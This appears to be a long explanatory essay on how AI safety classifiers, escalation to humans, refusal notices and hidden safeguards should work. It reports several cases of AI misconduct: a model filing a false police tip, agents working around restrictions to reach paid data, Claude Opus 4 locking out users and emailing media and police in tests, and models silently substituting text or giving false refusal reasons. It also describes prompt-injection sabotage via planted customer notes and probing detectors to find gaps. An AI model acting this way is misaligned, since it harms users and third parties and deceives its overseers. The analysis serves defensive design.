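A classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks subagents twice. It first checks a task when the main agent delegates it, and can refuse it, because the subagent will treat its instructions as if they came from the user. It checks again when the subagent returns its results, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. The classifier then reviews everything the subagent did, but if it finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the results. This seems sensible, since discarding the results wouldn't undo the subagent's actions and would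 leave the main agent unaware of them.

### When outsiders can cause a stop

Classifiers may also check the files and web pages a model reads, so an outsider's text can raise an alarm. In the migration, customers wrote some of the text. A customer could paste a passage about making weapons into the notes field of their own account and stop the company's migration when the agent read the passage. They wouldn't need control of the agent or access to the database. Such an alarm gives little reason to suspect the user.

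Claude Code's design limits this sort of sabotage. A probe scans files, web pages and tool results for planted instructions, and when it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to Claude's context and lets the work continue. The classifier that blocks actions doesn't receive tool results, so text in a customer's record could trigger it only by leading Claude to attempt forbidden actions. Three blocks in a row would then end an unattended session.

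Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with a comparable automatic reviewer, 5.83% succeeded. With all permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded, so most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves. An attack counted as successful only if it led to something irreversible and harmful, such as stealing data. One that only stopped the agent would have counted as a failed attack, so the test doesn't measure how easily an outsider could interrupt a task.

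For a migration, the best protection is to keep the model from reading the records. The agent can write and test a program that moves them, including the notes field, without any model processing the text. If the agent has to read each record, for example to sort complaints from orders, the software should set a flagged record aside and continue with the other 999. A customer who plants alarming text would then delay only their own record.

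## Handing the case to a human

Some alarms raise a question that software can't settle, such as whether a user describing a violent plan is writing a novel. The system can then pass the decision to a person, who may be the user, someone at the business that runs the application, a reviewer at the company that provides the model, or an outsider such as a police officer.

### Who receives the case

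The four differ in how quickly they can act and in what they can see. The times below are rough estimates.

| Escalation | Who decides | How fast | What they see | The response meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user to confirm | The user | Seconds, if they are present | The proposed action and the conversation | The next action waits |
| Alert the business | Its own staff | Minutes to a day | Its logs and customer records | Stopped or limited |
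| Send to the provider's reviewers | Trained staff | Minutes to days | The flagged conversation and earlier flags on the account | Already stopped, refused or redirected |
| Tell an outside party | Usually the provider's staff, after a review | Hours to days | A summary and some extracts | Over long before |

Asking the user to confirm is useless if the user is the source of the danger. The business that deployed the model knows its systems best, but only the model provider's reviewers can see one person trying the same attack through ten applications. The police can intervene in person, but they usually know the least about the conversation.

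A person reading a chat won't wait an hour for a reviewer, so the software has to choose a response before a reviewer sees the case, except when the user is confirming an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects models trying to escape a testing environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. If the human is slow to respond, the task stays stopped.

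If someone seems suicidal, the model should instead keep talking to them and offer a crisis line while a reviewer reads the case.

The chemistry student's conversation shouldn't go to a human reviewer, because one borderline question about cleaning products isn't a good enough reason for a stranger to read it.

### How many people it takes

If a provider sends reviewers 1,000 alarms a day and each alarm takes six minutes to review, they need 100 hours a day to review them all. A person who reviews for six hours a day can review 60 alarms, so the provider needs 17 people on duty every day, which requires a staff of about 24 if each person works five days a week.

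Slight understaffing causes long delays. If 1,000 cases arrive each day and the team can handle only 900, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After a month, 3,000 cases are waiting, and a new one waits more than three days if the team works in order of arrival. The team should therefore review the most dangerous cases first, regardless of when they arrived.

A second automatic check reduces the work far more than hiring does. Suppose 90 of the 1,000 alarms are right, as in the earlier example, and the check wrongly dismisses 5% of those 90.

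| Filter | Cases for reviewers | Correct alarms among them | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 90 | 100 |
| Removes three quarters of false alarms | 313 | About 86 | 31 |
| Removes 99% of false alarms | 95 | About 86 | 9.5 |

The filter loses four or five real cases, but reviewers may still catch more overall because the shorter queue helps them pay attention. They would find 77 real cases if they recognized 90% of those in the short queue, compared with 63 if they recognized 70% of those among 1,000 mostly false alarms. These percentages are invented, but people do get worse at spotting dangerous content as they review more cases. Anthropic's paid testers refused far fewer dangerous commands once they had seen 50 or more prompts. At six minutes a case, a reviewer reaches the fiftieth after five hours.

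People approve without reading because approving has nearly always been right. If 91 of every 100 alarms are false, a reviewer who dismisses them all is right 91% of the time and finishes early. A provider can counter this by mixing in test cases whose correct answer it already knows. If one case in 20 were a test, each reviewer would see three a day, enough to show within a few weeks who has stopped reading. The tests would take 5% of the team's time.

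### What the reviewer needs

A useful report lets someone make the decision without reconstructing what happened. For a threat, it might read:

> At 16:20, a classifier flagged this conversation for violence. The user named a school, said they wanted to hurt people there, and asked when it opens. The model refused and gave a crisis line. The classifier has flagged this account four times this month. About one in three such flags is correct. The account is still open. Please decide by 16:50 whether to close the case, suspend the account or send it to the referral team.

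The model's report to the reviewer should keep to what the user wrote and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. "The user is planning an attack" would be a guess, and a tired reviewer might accept it. The report should also give the alarm's usual accuracy, because a reviewer who doesn't know it may trust every alarm or none. The model should attach the relevant messages word for word and make the rest of the conversation available on request, so that reviewers read no more private material than they need.

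Reviewers should also record their reasons when they decide to do nothing, because months later the record may be the only way to tell a reasonable judgement from carelessness.

### When OpenAI tells someone outside

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it sends conversations about harming other people to a small team of reviewers. The reviewers can ban the account, and OpenAI may refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, OpenAI wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

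Police can stop someone from attacking others, but an unannounced visit may frighten a person in crisis and discourage them from asking for help again. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, cites the company's statement that too many referrals could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced.

In September 2025, OpenAI added another option for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. If its system detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parent. OpenAI also said it was considering letting users choose a contact whom ChatGPT could reach in a severe case. This would answer much of the privacy objection, because the user would have agreed to the alert beforehand. It would work badly if the contact were contributing to the user's distress, which is also a risk with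 parents.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reported that employees discussed contacting Canadian police. According to Edelson, about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

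On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including two members of her family and six people at her former school. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account, so it didn't meet the threshold for referral. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer in June could have been right that nothing was imminent, even though the account's user went on to kill.

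OpenAI had already loosened its criteria by the time of the letter. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the account to the police. But it made that judgement after the attack, and the letter doesn't include an estimate of how many harmless people OpenAI would refer under the same rules.

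The letter also shows the limits of a ban. The shooter had opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed it. The company found that account only after her name became public. Banning someone without telling anyone else can leave reviewers with less information than before, because they can't see what the person does next unless they recognize the new account.

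British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 21, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province alleges Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who recommended calling the police. The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, and no court has ruled on it.

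In December, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the lawsuits over the shooting. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argued that it doesn't have a duty to warn like the one a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. It also argued that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

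Those numbers may help OpenAI in court, but they also show why judging one response at a time isn't enough. Even if each refusal was correct, a user who has received hundreds of them is a different case from a user who has received one. A provider can easily count serious refusals per account and send the account to a reviewer when the count gets high. But here a reviewer had already seen the first account, so better detection alone would not have led to a call.

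No one can know whether a call in June would have prevented the attack. The police would have needed grounds to act and some way to stay involved for eight months. But a referral could have let them combine the chats with whatever else they knew about her, which OpenAI's reviewers could not do.

OpenAI has since reported more than 200 police referrals for the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. The number would be more informative if OpenAI also reported how many cases the reviewers considered and how many referrals the police found worth pursuing. OpenAI plans to begin publishing regular safety reports in early 2027.

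OpenAI is also changing what ChatGPT does before anyone calls the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the plans include more cautious answers when recent chats show warning signs and an automated way to end chats in which a user fixates on violence. Answering more cautiously is sensible while a reviewer reads the case. Ending the chat is riskier because ChatGPT can then no longer try to calm the person down.

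### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, though it had no suspicion to report. It had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a tip form. The model filled in the form as if it might have information about the case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

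The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the submission. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the submission of sensitive forms and three other kinds of unintended action, such as working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. That seems fair for the tip only because a spam filter caught it. If the filter had let it through, detectives could have spent 81 days on a false lead, or questioned someone, while the company that could have corrected it said nothing. Late notice also makes an incident harder to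 investigate, since logs expire and people forget.

The lesson for escalation is to notify the affected party as soon as someone confirms that the action happened. A two-sentence message giving the time, the form and the text would have let the police delete the tip. Anthropic could have explained later why the model acted.

### Should a model contact outsiders by itself?

The false tip was an accident, but a model could also send a report deliberately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which users did something seriously wrong and the model had access to a command line. When its instructions also told it to "take initiative", it often took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and emailing the media and law enforcement.

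The best argument for allowing this is that the people who would normally receive the alert may be the ones doing harm. If a company uses an agent to falsify safety tests, an alert to the company only warns the culprits. The provider's reviewers might also be too slow. If British Columbia's allegation is true, a company's leaders can also stop a report that its own safety staff want to make.

Tumbler Ridge is weaker support for the idea than it may seem. People at OpenAI had read the conversations and could have called the police. The dispute was about how much evidence should justify a call. A model that applied the same threshold would not have called them either, and lowering the threshold would have led it to report many other people too.

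If a model sent the 1,000 daily alarms in the earlier example straight to the police, 910 a day would be false at 9% precision, or about 84,000 a quarter. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter after human review. The police would soon learn to ignore the model's reports, including the correct ones.

A model often lacks the context it would need to judge a case well. An agent that finds payments missing from a company's accounts can't tell whether auditors are already investigating. It can't phone a colleague or notice that the "victim" in a document is a character in a play. A person who hears a threat from a friend usually knows much more about that friend than a model knows about its user.

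Someone could also manipulate the model into making a report. A stalker could type threats on a victim's unlocked laptop so that the model's report sends armed police to the victim's home. A dishonest employee could leave forged invoices where a rival's agent will read them. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gives quoted text and tool results no authority, so a model should ignore an email that tells it to call the police. This rule protects less against forged evidence, which doesn't need to contain instructions.

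People tell chatbots things they would tell few others. If a chatbot might report them before a human has read the conversation, some will stop asking for help with violent thoughts. Human review makes mistaken reports rarer and leaves someone accountable for them, but the possibility of being reported will still deter some people.

Claude's Constitution says that Claude should basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now. Anthropic accepts that whistleblowing by Claude could be justified in principle, but thinks Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and society is not prepared for it. Claude can raise its concerns, decline to take part, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so has set up for it.

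The October 2025 Model Spec supports the same conclusion. It commits OpenAI to protecting users' privacy and makes inaction the default when two of its highest-level rules conflict. Together with its rules on irreversible actions and agreed scope, these provisions leave little room for a model to call the police on its own.

For current models, the case against letting the model contact outside parties itself seems stronger, mainly because a provider can get much of the benefit more safely. The provider can give the model a channel to its reviewers that the user and the business can't block, and let those reviewers decide whether to contact anyone else. Businesses would have to know about this channel before they trusted a model with confidential work. The channel wouldn't help if the provider's leaders were suppressing the report, which is a reason to have an outside body check a sample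 of the cases the provider declined to refer.

### Training a model to escalate

A developer can teach escalation with examples in which the model has several options, such as continuing, asking the user, refusing or sending a report. The examples need to show when to escalate and to whom. An agent unsure whether to delete a file should ask the user, while one that finds evidence that the user is stealing customer records should alert the business.

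Reinforcement learning can then reward good decisions. Suppose the model gains 1 point for escalating a real case, loses $c$ for escalating a harmless one, and loses $m$ for missing a real one. If $q$ is the probability that the case is real, escalating has the higher expected reward when

$$q > \frac{c}{1 + c + m}$$

If $m$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.1, the model should escalate any case with more than about a 5% chance of being real. Raising $c$ to 1 moves the threshold to 33%. A developer who sets a very low penalty for needless reports will therefore get many of them. The value of $c$ should reflect the six minutes of a reviewer's time and the user's loss of privacy.

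Unrealistic training examples can cause the same problem even when the rewards are sensible. If half the training examples were harmful, the alarm that is right about 9% of the time in ordinary traffic would be right 99.9% of the time. A model trained on them would trust the alarm far too much in ordinary traffic. Developers can add many more harmless cases, especially ones that look alarming, and adjust the threshold using real traffic.

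Too little escalation is also a problem. Anthropic classifies most of the unintended actions in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Training should therefore reward an agent for telling a person that it is stuck. Otherwise, a penalty for needless reports could teach it to keep going.

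A developer can check how well the model chooses which cases to escalate by recording what people do with each report. If reviewers close nearly all of the reports without acting, the model is probably escalating too readily, though the reviewers may simply have stopped reading them. Giving a sample of the closed cases to a second reviewer without revealing the first decision would help show which explanation is right.

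## What to tell the user, and what that tells an attacker

Suppose the chemistry answer stops just after the advice to open a window. The student needs to know that the answer is incomplete and roughly why it stopped, and someone probing the detector for weaknesses wants to know the same things. The provider usually can't tell them apart, so both see the same notice.

### How much a stop reveals

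Information theory uses bits to measure how much an observer learns. Seeing the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. If a request can have $K$ different outcomes, seeing which one occurred gives at most $\log_2 K$ bits.

A system that either stops a response or doesn't has two outcomes, so it reveals at most 1 bit per request. Claude's API can also include a category with a refusal, and Anthropic lists five: cyber harm, biological harm, development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general category for other harms. Counting refusals with no category and responses that aren't refused, there are seven outcomes, which reveal at most 2.8 bits.

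The point where a response stops can reveal far more. If it can stop after any of 1,000 tokens, the exact position can add about 10 bits of information.

| What someone can see | Possible outcomes | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the response stopped | 2 | 1.0 |
| Whether it stopped, and the label | 7 | 2.8 |
| Whether it stopped, and after which of 50 sentences | 51 | 5.7 |
| Whether it stopped, and after which of 1,000 tokens | 1,001 | 10.0 |
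| Whether it stopped, the label and the exact token | 6,001 | 12.6 |

These are upper limits because they assume that every outcome is equally likely. If a system stopped 1% of requests, seeing whether it stopped would give only 0.08 bits on average. Labels are often predictable too. Suppose someone asks only about biology and the system stops half of the requests, with the biology label on 95% of the stops and no label on the other 5%. Each outcome then gives about 1.1 bits on average, instead of 2.8.

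The figure is lower still because tokens are chosen partly at random. The same request might stop at token 240 once and at token 310 the next time, so the stopping position depends partly on chance and not only on the detector. An attacker also learns much the same thing from similar requests, so sending a hundred of them yields less than a hundred times as much information as sending one.

Even so, the table helps a developer decide what to leave out. The exact stopping position is probably the biggest leak, and the student gains nothing from learning that the answer stopped at token 412 and not 405. Ending the visible text at the last complete sentence cuts the maximum leak from 10 bits to 5.7. The developer should also check that the position doesn't show up elsewhere, such as in a displayed token count.

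The count covers only what a stop reveals about the detector, but partial output also leaks content. If the answer has already named the two products, the attacker has the dangerous fact, and stopping right after it suggests that the fact matters. That could be more useful to the attacker than any number of bits about the detector. Holding text back until it passes a check prevents most of this and still lets the student keep the safety advice.

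### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

A provider could also try to reveal nothing by weakening the answer without saying so. Anthropic planned to do this when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026.

The plan appeared in the model's system card, a 319-page document on its tests and safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing the most advanced models, known as frontier models. Its examples were software for training such models and the design of AI chips. According to the original wording, which the software developer Simon Willison copied onto his blog (Willison, 2026), these safeguards would "not be visible to the user", unlike the ones for biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by changing the prompt, steering the model's activations or adding a small set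 of specially trained weights.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The share of traffic affected could be much higher within those organizations. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. The true share is probably lower, since organizations that train AI models tend to be heavy users.

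The original text, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". A deliberately weakened answer hardly seems to meet that description.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction, and both remain in the revised system card. It worried that Claude could speed up AI development in general, and in particular help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the terms don't stop people who ignore them. Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how severe these risks were.

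The reaction was hostile, including from people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Goldman (2026) reported several complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the plan "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked about a model that becomes "a bit dumb" when Alzheimer's research requires some AI.

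Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding others back, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic's lead would grow. If the aim was to slow AI down, he said, the leading company should stop using its own model for this work and let everyone else use it.

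Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, objected mainly to the concealment. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters, even oversensitive ones. But he could no longer trust the model in his own field, because he would never know when it was withholding help. He asked why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier, as it did for biology.

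Anthropic reversed the decision on June 10. It apologized, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. It revised the system card the next day.

Anthropic kept the restriction and added a national security argument for it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. Howard's objection therefore still stands, and Willison also wanted Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the restriction, arguing that a company may legitimately stop rivals from using its model to compete with it, but agrees that hiding the restriction was a serious mistake. Lambert welcomed the quick change, though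 he thought it didn't fully restore trust.

### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic argued for secrecy in its post for developers, which Willison quoted. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one can target a narrower set of requests. Anthropic could therefore release the model quickly and with very few false alarms.

People who can see each stop can probe the classifier over many requests to work out roughly what it blocks, then look for harmful requests that it just misses. The provider therefore needs a wide safety margin, as described earlier, and honest people whose requests fall inside it get interrupted. If nobody can see the stops, the provider can use a smaller margin and interrupt fewer people.

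Anthropic estimates that the hidden safeguard affects about 300 in every million requests. Suppose that 100 of these are requests Anthropic wants to hinder and 200 are false alarms, and that a visible safeguard would have to flag 900 requests to catch the same 100, with 800 false alarms. Hiding the safeguard then avoids 600 false alarms, but the other 200 harmless requests get worse answers without warning. For the people who sent those 800 requests, taken as a group, hiding is better only if a secretly weakened answer does less than four times as much harm as an open switch to another model.

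It could easily do more harm. An engineer who sees a notice can use Opus's answer or try another company's model, and may lose a few minutes, but without a notice they could spend a week building on bad advice. Openness does better with the invented numbers used here, but it wouldn't if the visible safeguard had to be 50 times as broad, so Anthropic's argument is worth taking seriously.

The calculation leaves out everyone whose requests the safeguard never affected. Once the system card was public, any engineer who got a poor answer about training software had reason to suspect that the safeguard was the cause. Anthropic had disclosed the policy but not the individual cases, so people whose requests were in the other 99.97% of traffic couldn't confirm that they were getting the model's best answers.

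Secrecy also makes false alarms harder to find. Users can't report an interruption they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost one of its main ways to discover mistakes. Outsiders would have had no way to check whether there were very few false alarms.

Attackers may still detect a hidden safeguard, because a weakened answer differs from a full one and AI developers routinely measure how well their code performs. The large, well-funded developers that worried Anthropic most were probably better able to notice the difference than a university group. Secrecy would work better where checking an answer is slow and expensive, as it often is in biology, but a researcher who relied on a weakened answer there could also lose months of work.

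Weakening a model can also have unplanned effects. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic describes as apparent distress in the model. The launched version didn't increase the signs of distress. Anthropic reports that the model prefers the visible version but still has some concerns. Whatever one thinks about a model's welfare, a developer who deliberately impairs it on some tasks has to test whether it still works properly on the others.

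Later evidence suggests that Anthropic mainly needed more time to refine the visible safeguard. In June, it warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers. By September 2026, it listed frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false-alarm rates. It hasn't published the rates, so the visible classifier may still be broader than the hidden one would have been. But if three months was enough to make the visible classifier fairly accurate, Anthropic could have accepted extra false alarms for those months, as it did in biology.

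### Silent changes in other models

Hidden changes to answers aren't unique to Fable 5. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues, such as abortion and criminal justice. Open refusals ranged from 1.2% of articles for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

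Those rates count only explicit refusals, not responses that failed to repeat the text in some other way. In February 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek refused to repeat a Wikipedia article about Taiwan. In April, it appeared to comply but produced a different text, which described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China". A refusal would have given readers a reason to look elsewhere, but a reader who hadn't seen the original could have taken this text for Wikipedia's.

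The same request can also produce both kinds of failure. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 on 100 occasions to repeat the article on abortion. It openly refused 88 times and failed to comply in less explicit ways the other 12. Counting only open refusals would have suggested that the model complied 12% of the time, when it never did.

Dai and colleagues also call some milder responses deceptive, including ones where the model agrees to repeat an article, stops partway and asks whether to continue. This seems too harsh when the model says it has stopped. GPT-5 sometimes offered a version with graphic passages removed, which is also fairly open about the change. The Taiwan answer is worse because the model gave no sign that it had replaced the text.

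A model can refuse openly and still give a doubtful reason. GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for 69.8% of its refusals. It called an article on the persecution of Uyghurs too long to repeat, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times. Other refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying. A vague reason would have been better than a false one, because someone who believes the problem is length will waste time shortening the request.

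This research depended on sending many requests and recording which ones the models refused, which is also how an attacker would learn about a safeguard. Hiding stops from attackers therefore also hides them from independent researchers. Dai and colleagues found the silent changes so hard to detect, even when reading hundreds of responses by hand, that they left these changes out of their automatic monitoring.

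### The duty to be open about declining

Under Claude's Constitution, Claude doesn't have to explain why it is declining, but it must not hide that it is declining or quietly give a worse answer. It should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere. A business that builds on Claude can't instruct it to do otherwise.

This rule sets a sensible limit. Telling users that the model stopped gives an attacker at most 1 bit of information, and an attacker who wanted a particular recipe will often notice that it's missing anyway. The student may not notice, because they don't know what a complete answer would contain. So disclosing the stop usually helps the honest user more than the attacker. The reasons for stopping can reveal much more about the detector, and they are sometimes dangerous themselves. For example, "I can't discuss this pair because together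 they release a deadly gas" would answer the forbidden question.

The model should at least tell the student something like "I can't continue with this part of the answer," so that they can read the labels or phone a poison centre instead. The rule also applies to partial help, such as an answer that explains ventilation but leaves out the reaction.

The constitution guides Claude's own conduct, but the hidden safeguard would have acted on Claude from outside. Claude might have had no way of knowing that altered instructions or activations had made its answer worse. It could have followed the rule as well as it was able, and the user would still have received the kind of answer the rule is meant to prevent. A developer should therefore apply the rule to the whole system, including the software around the model.

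### What users want from a refusal

Research suggests that users care more about getting some help than about getting a detailed reason for a refusal. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of how people react when a model turns down a request, one on things the model was unable to do and the other on things its policies ruled out. The studies compared four styles of refusal: a brief one without a reason, a factual one, one that diverted the user to something else, and one that expressed an opinion.

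Participants found the brief refusal more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. Chatbots in 2024 were much less capable than today's, but people probably still dislike unexplained refusals.

A larger experiment, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), had 480 people rate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. The way of holding back they liked best was partial compliance, in which the model gives general information without usable detail. It more than halved negative reactions compared with a flat refusal. Nine leading models rarely responded this way, and six reward models, which score answers during training, rarely favoured it. Developers who train on those scores may therefore be teaching their models a style that users dislike.

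The participants' assigned point of view, either harmless or malicious, made almost no difference to their ratings. A developer can learn little about real attackers from this, because pretending to have a bad motive isn't the same as having one, and the researchers couldn't confirm that people kept to their roles. All the participants were also in the United States.

These results make the conflict less severe than it first seems. The student mostly wants to know what to do about the fumes, and offering first-aid advice reveals almost nothing about the detector. That advice could still be an unsafe redirect, so the detector should check it too.

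The experiments don't show how people react when an answer breaks off halfway. Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* rated single, prepared responses. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) also used prepared responses, so people couldn't rephrase a question and try again. The responses appeared in random order, so the study couldn't test whether a refusal changed how people judged the next answer. A developer who wants to know whether an interruption damages trust would have to measure that on a live system, for example by checking whether users come back.

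### Explaining a stop without describing the detector

A developer can give the user a true reason that is too general to help an attacker much with probing, such as the topic of the request. Repeating the topic reveals little because the student already knows that they asked about toxic gas, as would an attacker, but naming the words that triggered the alarm reveals a lot.

| Notice | Value to the student | Value to an attacker |
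|---|---|---|
| "This answer is incomplete." | They won't mistake a fragment for full advice | The fact of the stop |
| "A safety check stopped this answer. I can still explain storage and first aid." | They also know what to ask next | Almost nothing more |
| "A safety check for chemical harm stopped this answer." | They can report a mistake more precisely | The category |
| A notice with the exact words and score that triggered the stop | Very little more | A detailed guide to the detector |

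The second notice will be enough for most people. The third is better for developers and professionals, who may need the category to fix their application or apply for wider access. The exact words and scores belong in the provider's private records, where staff can use them to investigate a complaint.

A long request with several parts is harder to handle. If a student sends ten questions and one causes the stop, naming that question gives an attacker up to 3.3 bits of information, but not naming it could leave the student without nine harmless answers. The system could answer the nine harmless questions and decline the other one. This reveals the same information, but the student gets the nine answers.

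Providers can also make probing more expensive, which is why Anthropic charges for refusals involving biology, frontier AI development or attempts to extract a model's reasoning, even when Claude has written nothing. Refusals in the cyber and general categories, and those without a category, are free if they come before any output. This spares honest users the charge where mistaken refusals are more common.

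The charge alone won't stop many people. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens at launch, so a refused request of 400 tokens would cost less than half a cent, and 10,000 of them would cost $40. The same number of 100,000-token requests would cost $10,000, so charging deters long requests more than short ones. A payment record may also help the provider connect accounts that belong to the same person.

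Account-level signals are probably more effective because they combine evidence from many requests. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of real traffic. If flags were independent, a typical user who sent 1,000 requests would have about a 61% chance of no flags and less than a one-in-a-billion chance of ten or more. An account with ten flags is therefore worth reviewing, even if each notice revealed very little.

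Repeated flags on an account aren't independent evidence of an attack, since a toxicologist could trigger ten in a morning of ordinary work. A high count identifies people who often ask about dangerous subjects, but separating attackers from professionals takes other information. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* mentions that the company is factoring in "a range of account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests, but doesn't list them. Keeping the list private is reasonable, provided that users still learn when a safeguard has affected their answer.

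### Appeals and verified access

An honest user who gets only a general reason needs some way to challenge the decision. Anthropic lets users report a wrongly blocked request with a feedback button, and it uses the reports to narrow its classifiers. If a request to see the model's reasoning still fails after rewording, developers can contact support with the request's ID. This feedback improves the system for later users, but the person who sends it isn't guaranteed an answer or a reversal.

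In a real appeal, a person would review the case and reply. The reviewer could see the detector's private records and give a fuller explanation than an automatic notice, because an appeal is slow and the provider knows which account made it. An attacker who needed hundreds of explanations would have to file hundreds of appeals. Reviewers still shouldn't disclose the exact trigger. The provider would also need enough staff to answer within a useful time, since an answer in three days would do little to help the chemistry student.

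Verified access suits people who would otherwise have to appeal every day. The provider checks who they are and what they do, then relaxes some of its safeguards for them. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for legitimate defensive security work. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organizations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research and development.

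Verifying users replaces some of the secrecy with accountability. If a vaccine laboratory has signed an agreement and the provider knows who uses the account, a detailed explanation is less risky than for an anonymous user. The provider still has to watch for dishonest employees and for stolen accounts, since a verified account has fewer restrictions and is more useful to a thief.

These programmes leave some users out. Opus 5.5 isn't available in the cyber programme, so a security team that wants fewer restrictions has to use an older model. The biology programme is for organizations, so it excludes independent researchers and students with unusual projects. Anthropic's help page describes no similar programme for people whose AI research triggers the frontier-development classifier. Under the original plan, they wouldn't have known that a safeguard had stopped them. Now they can see that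 it has, but they have to rely on the feedback button to get it changed.

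## Testing the response to an alarm

Running harmful requests through a finished system produces a single score for the detector and the response to its alarm combined. If the detector catches 90% of harmful outputs and the refusal that follows works 80% of the time, the system stops 72% of them. A system whose detector catches only 72% but whose refusal always works would get the same score, though it needs different repairs. The developer can tell the two systems apart by setting off the alarm on purpose and scoring only what happens next.

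### The forced-alarm test

The test needs responses that start harmlessly and turn harmful, harmless responses that look similar, and some agent tasks. It works like this:

1. People mark the first harmful sentence in each harmful response.
2. The developer saves each harmful response at several points, such as one sentence before the mark, at the end of the marked sentence, and 50 tokens later. They save harmless responses at similar depths, and agent tasks between steps that belong together, such as deleting batch six and writing it.
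3. With the real detector switched off, the test software restarts the model from a saved point and sends the alarm signal.
4. The software records everything the user would see, with times, and every tool call that runs.
5. It repeats each case several times, since the results will vary.

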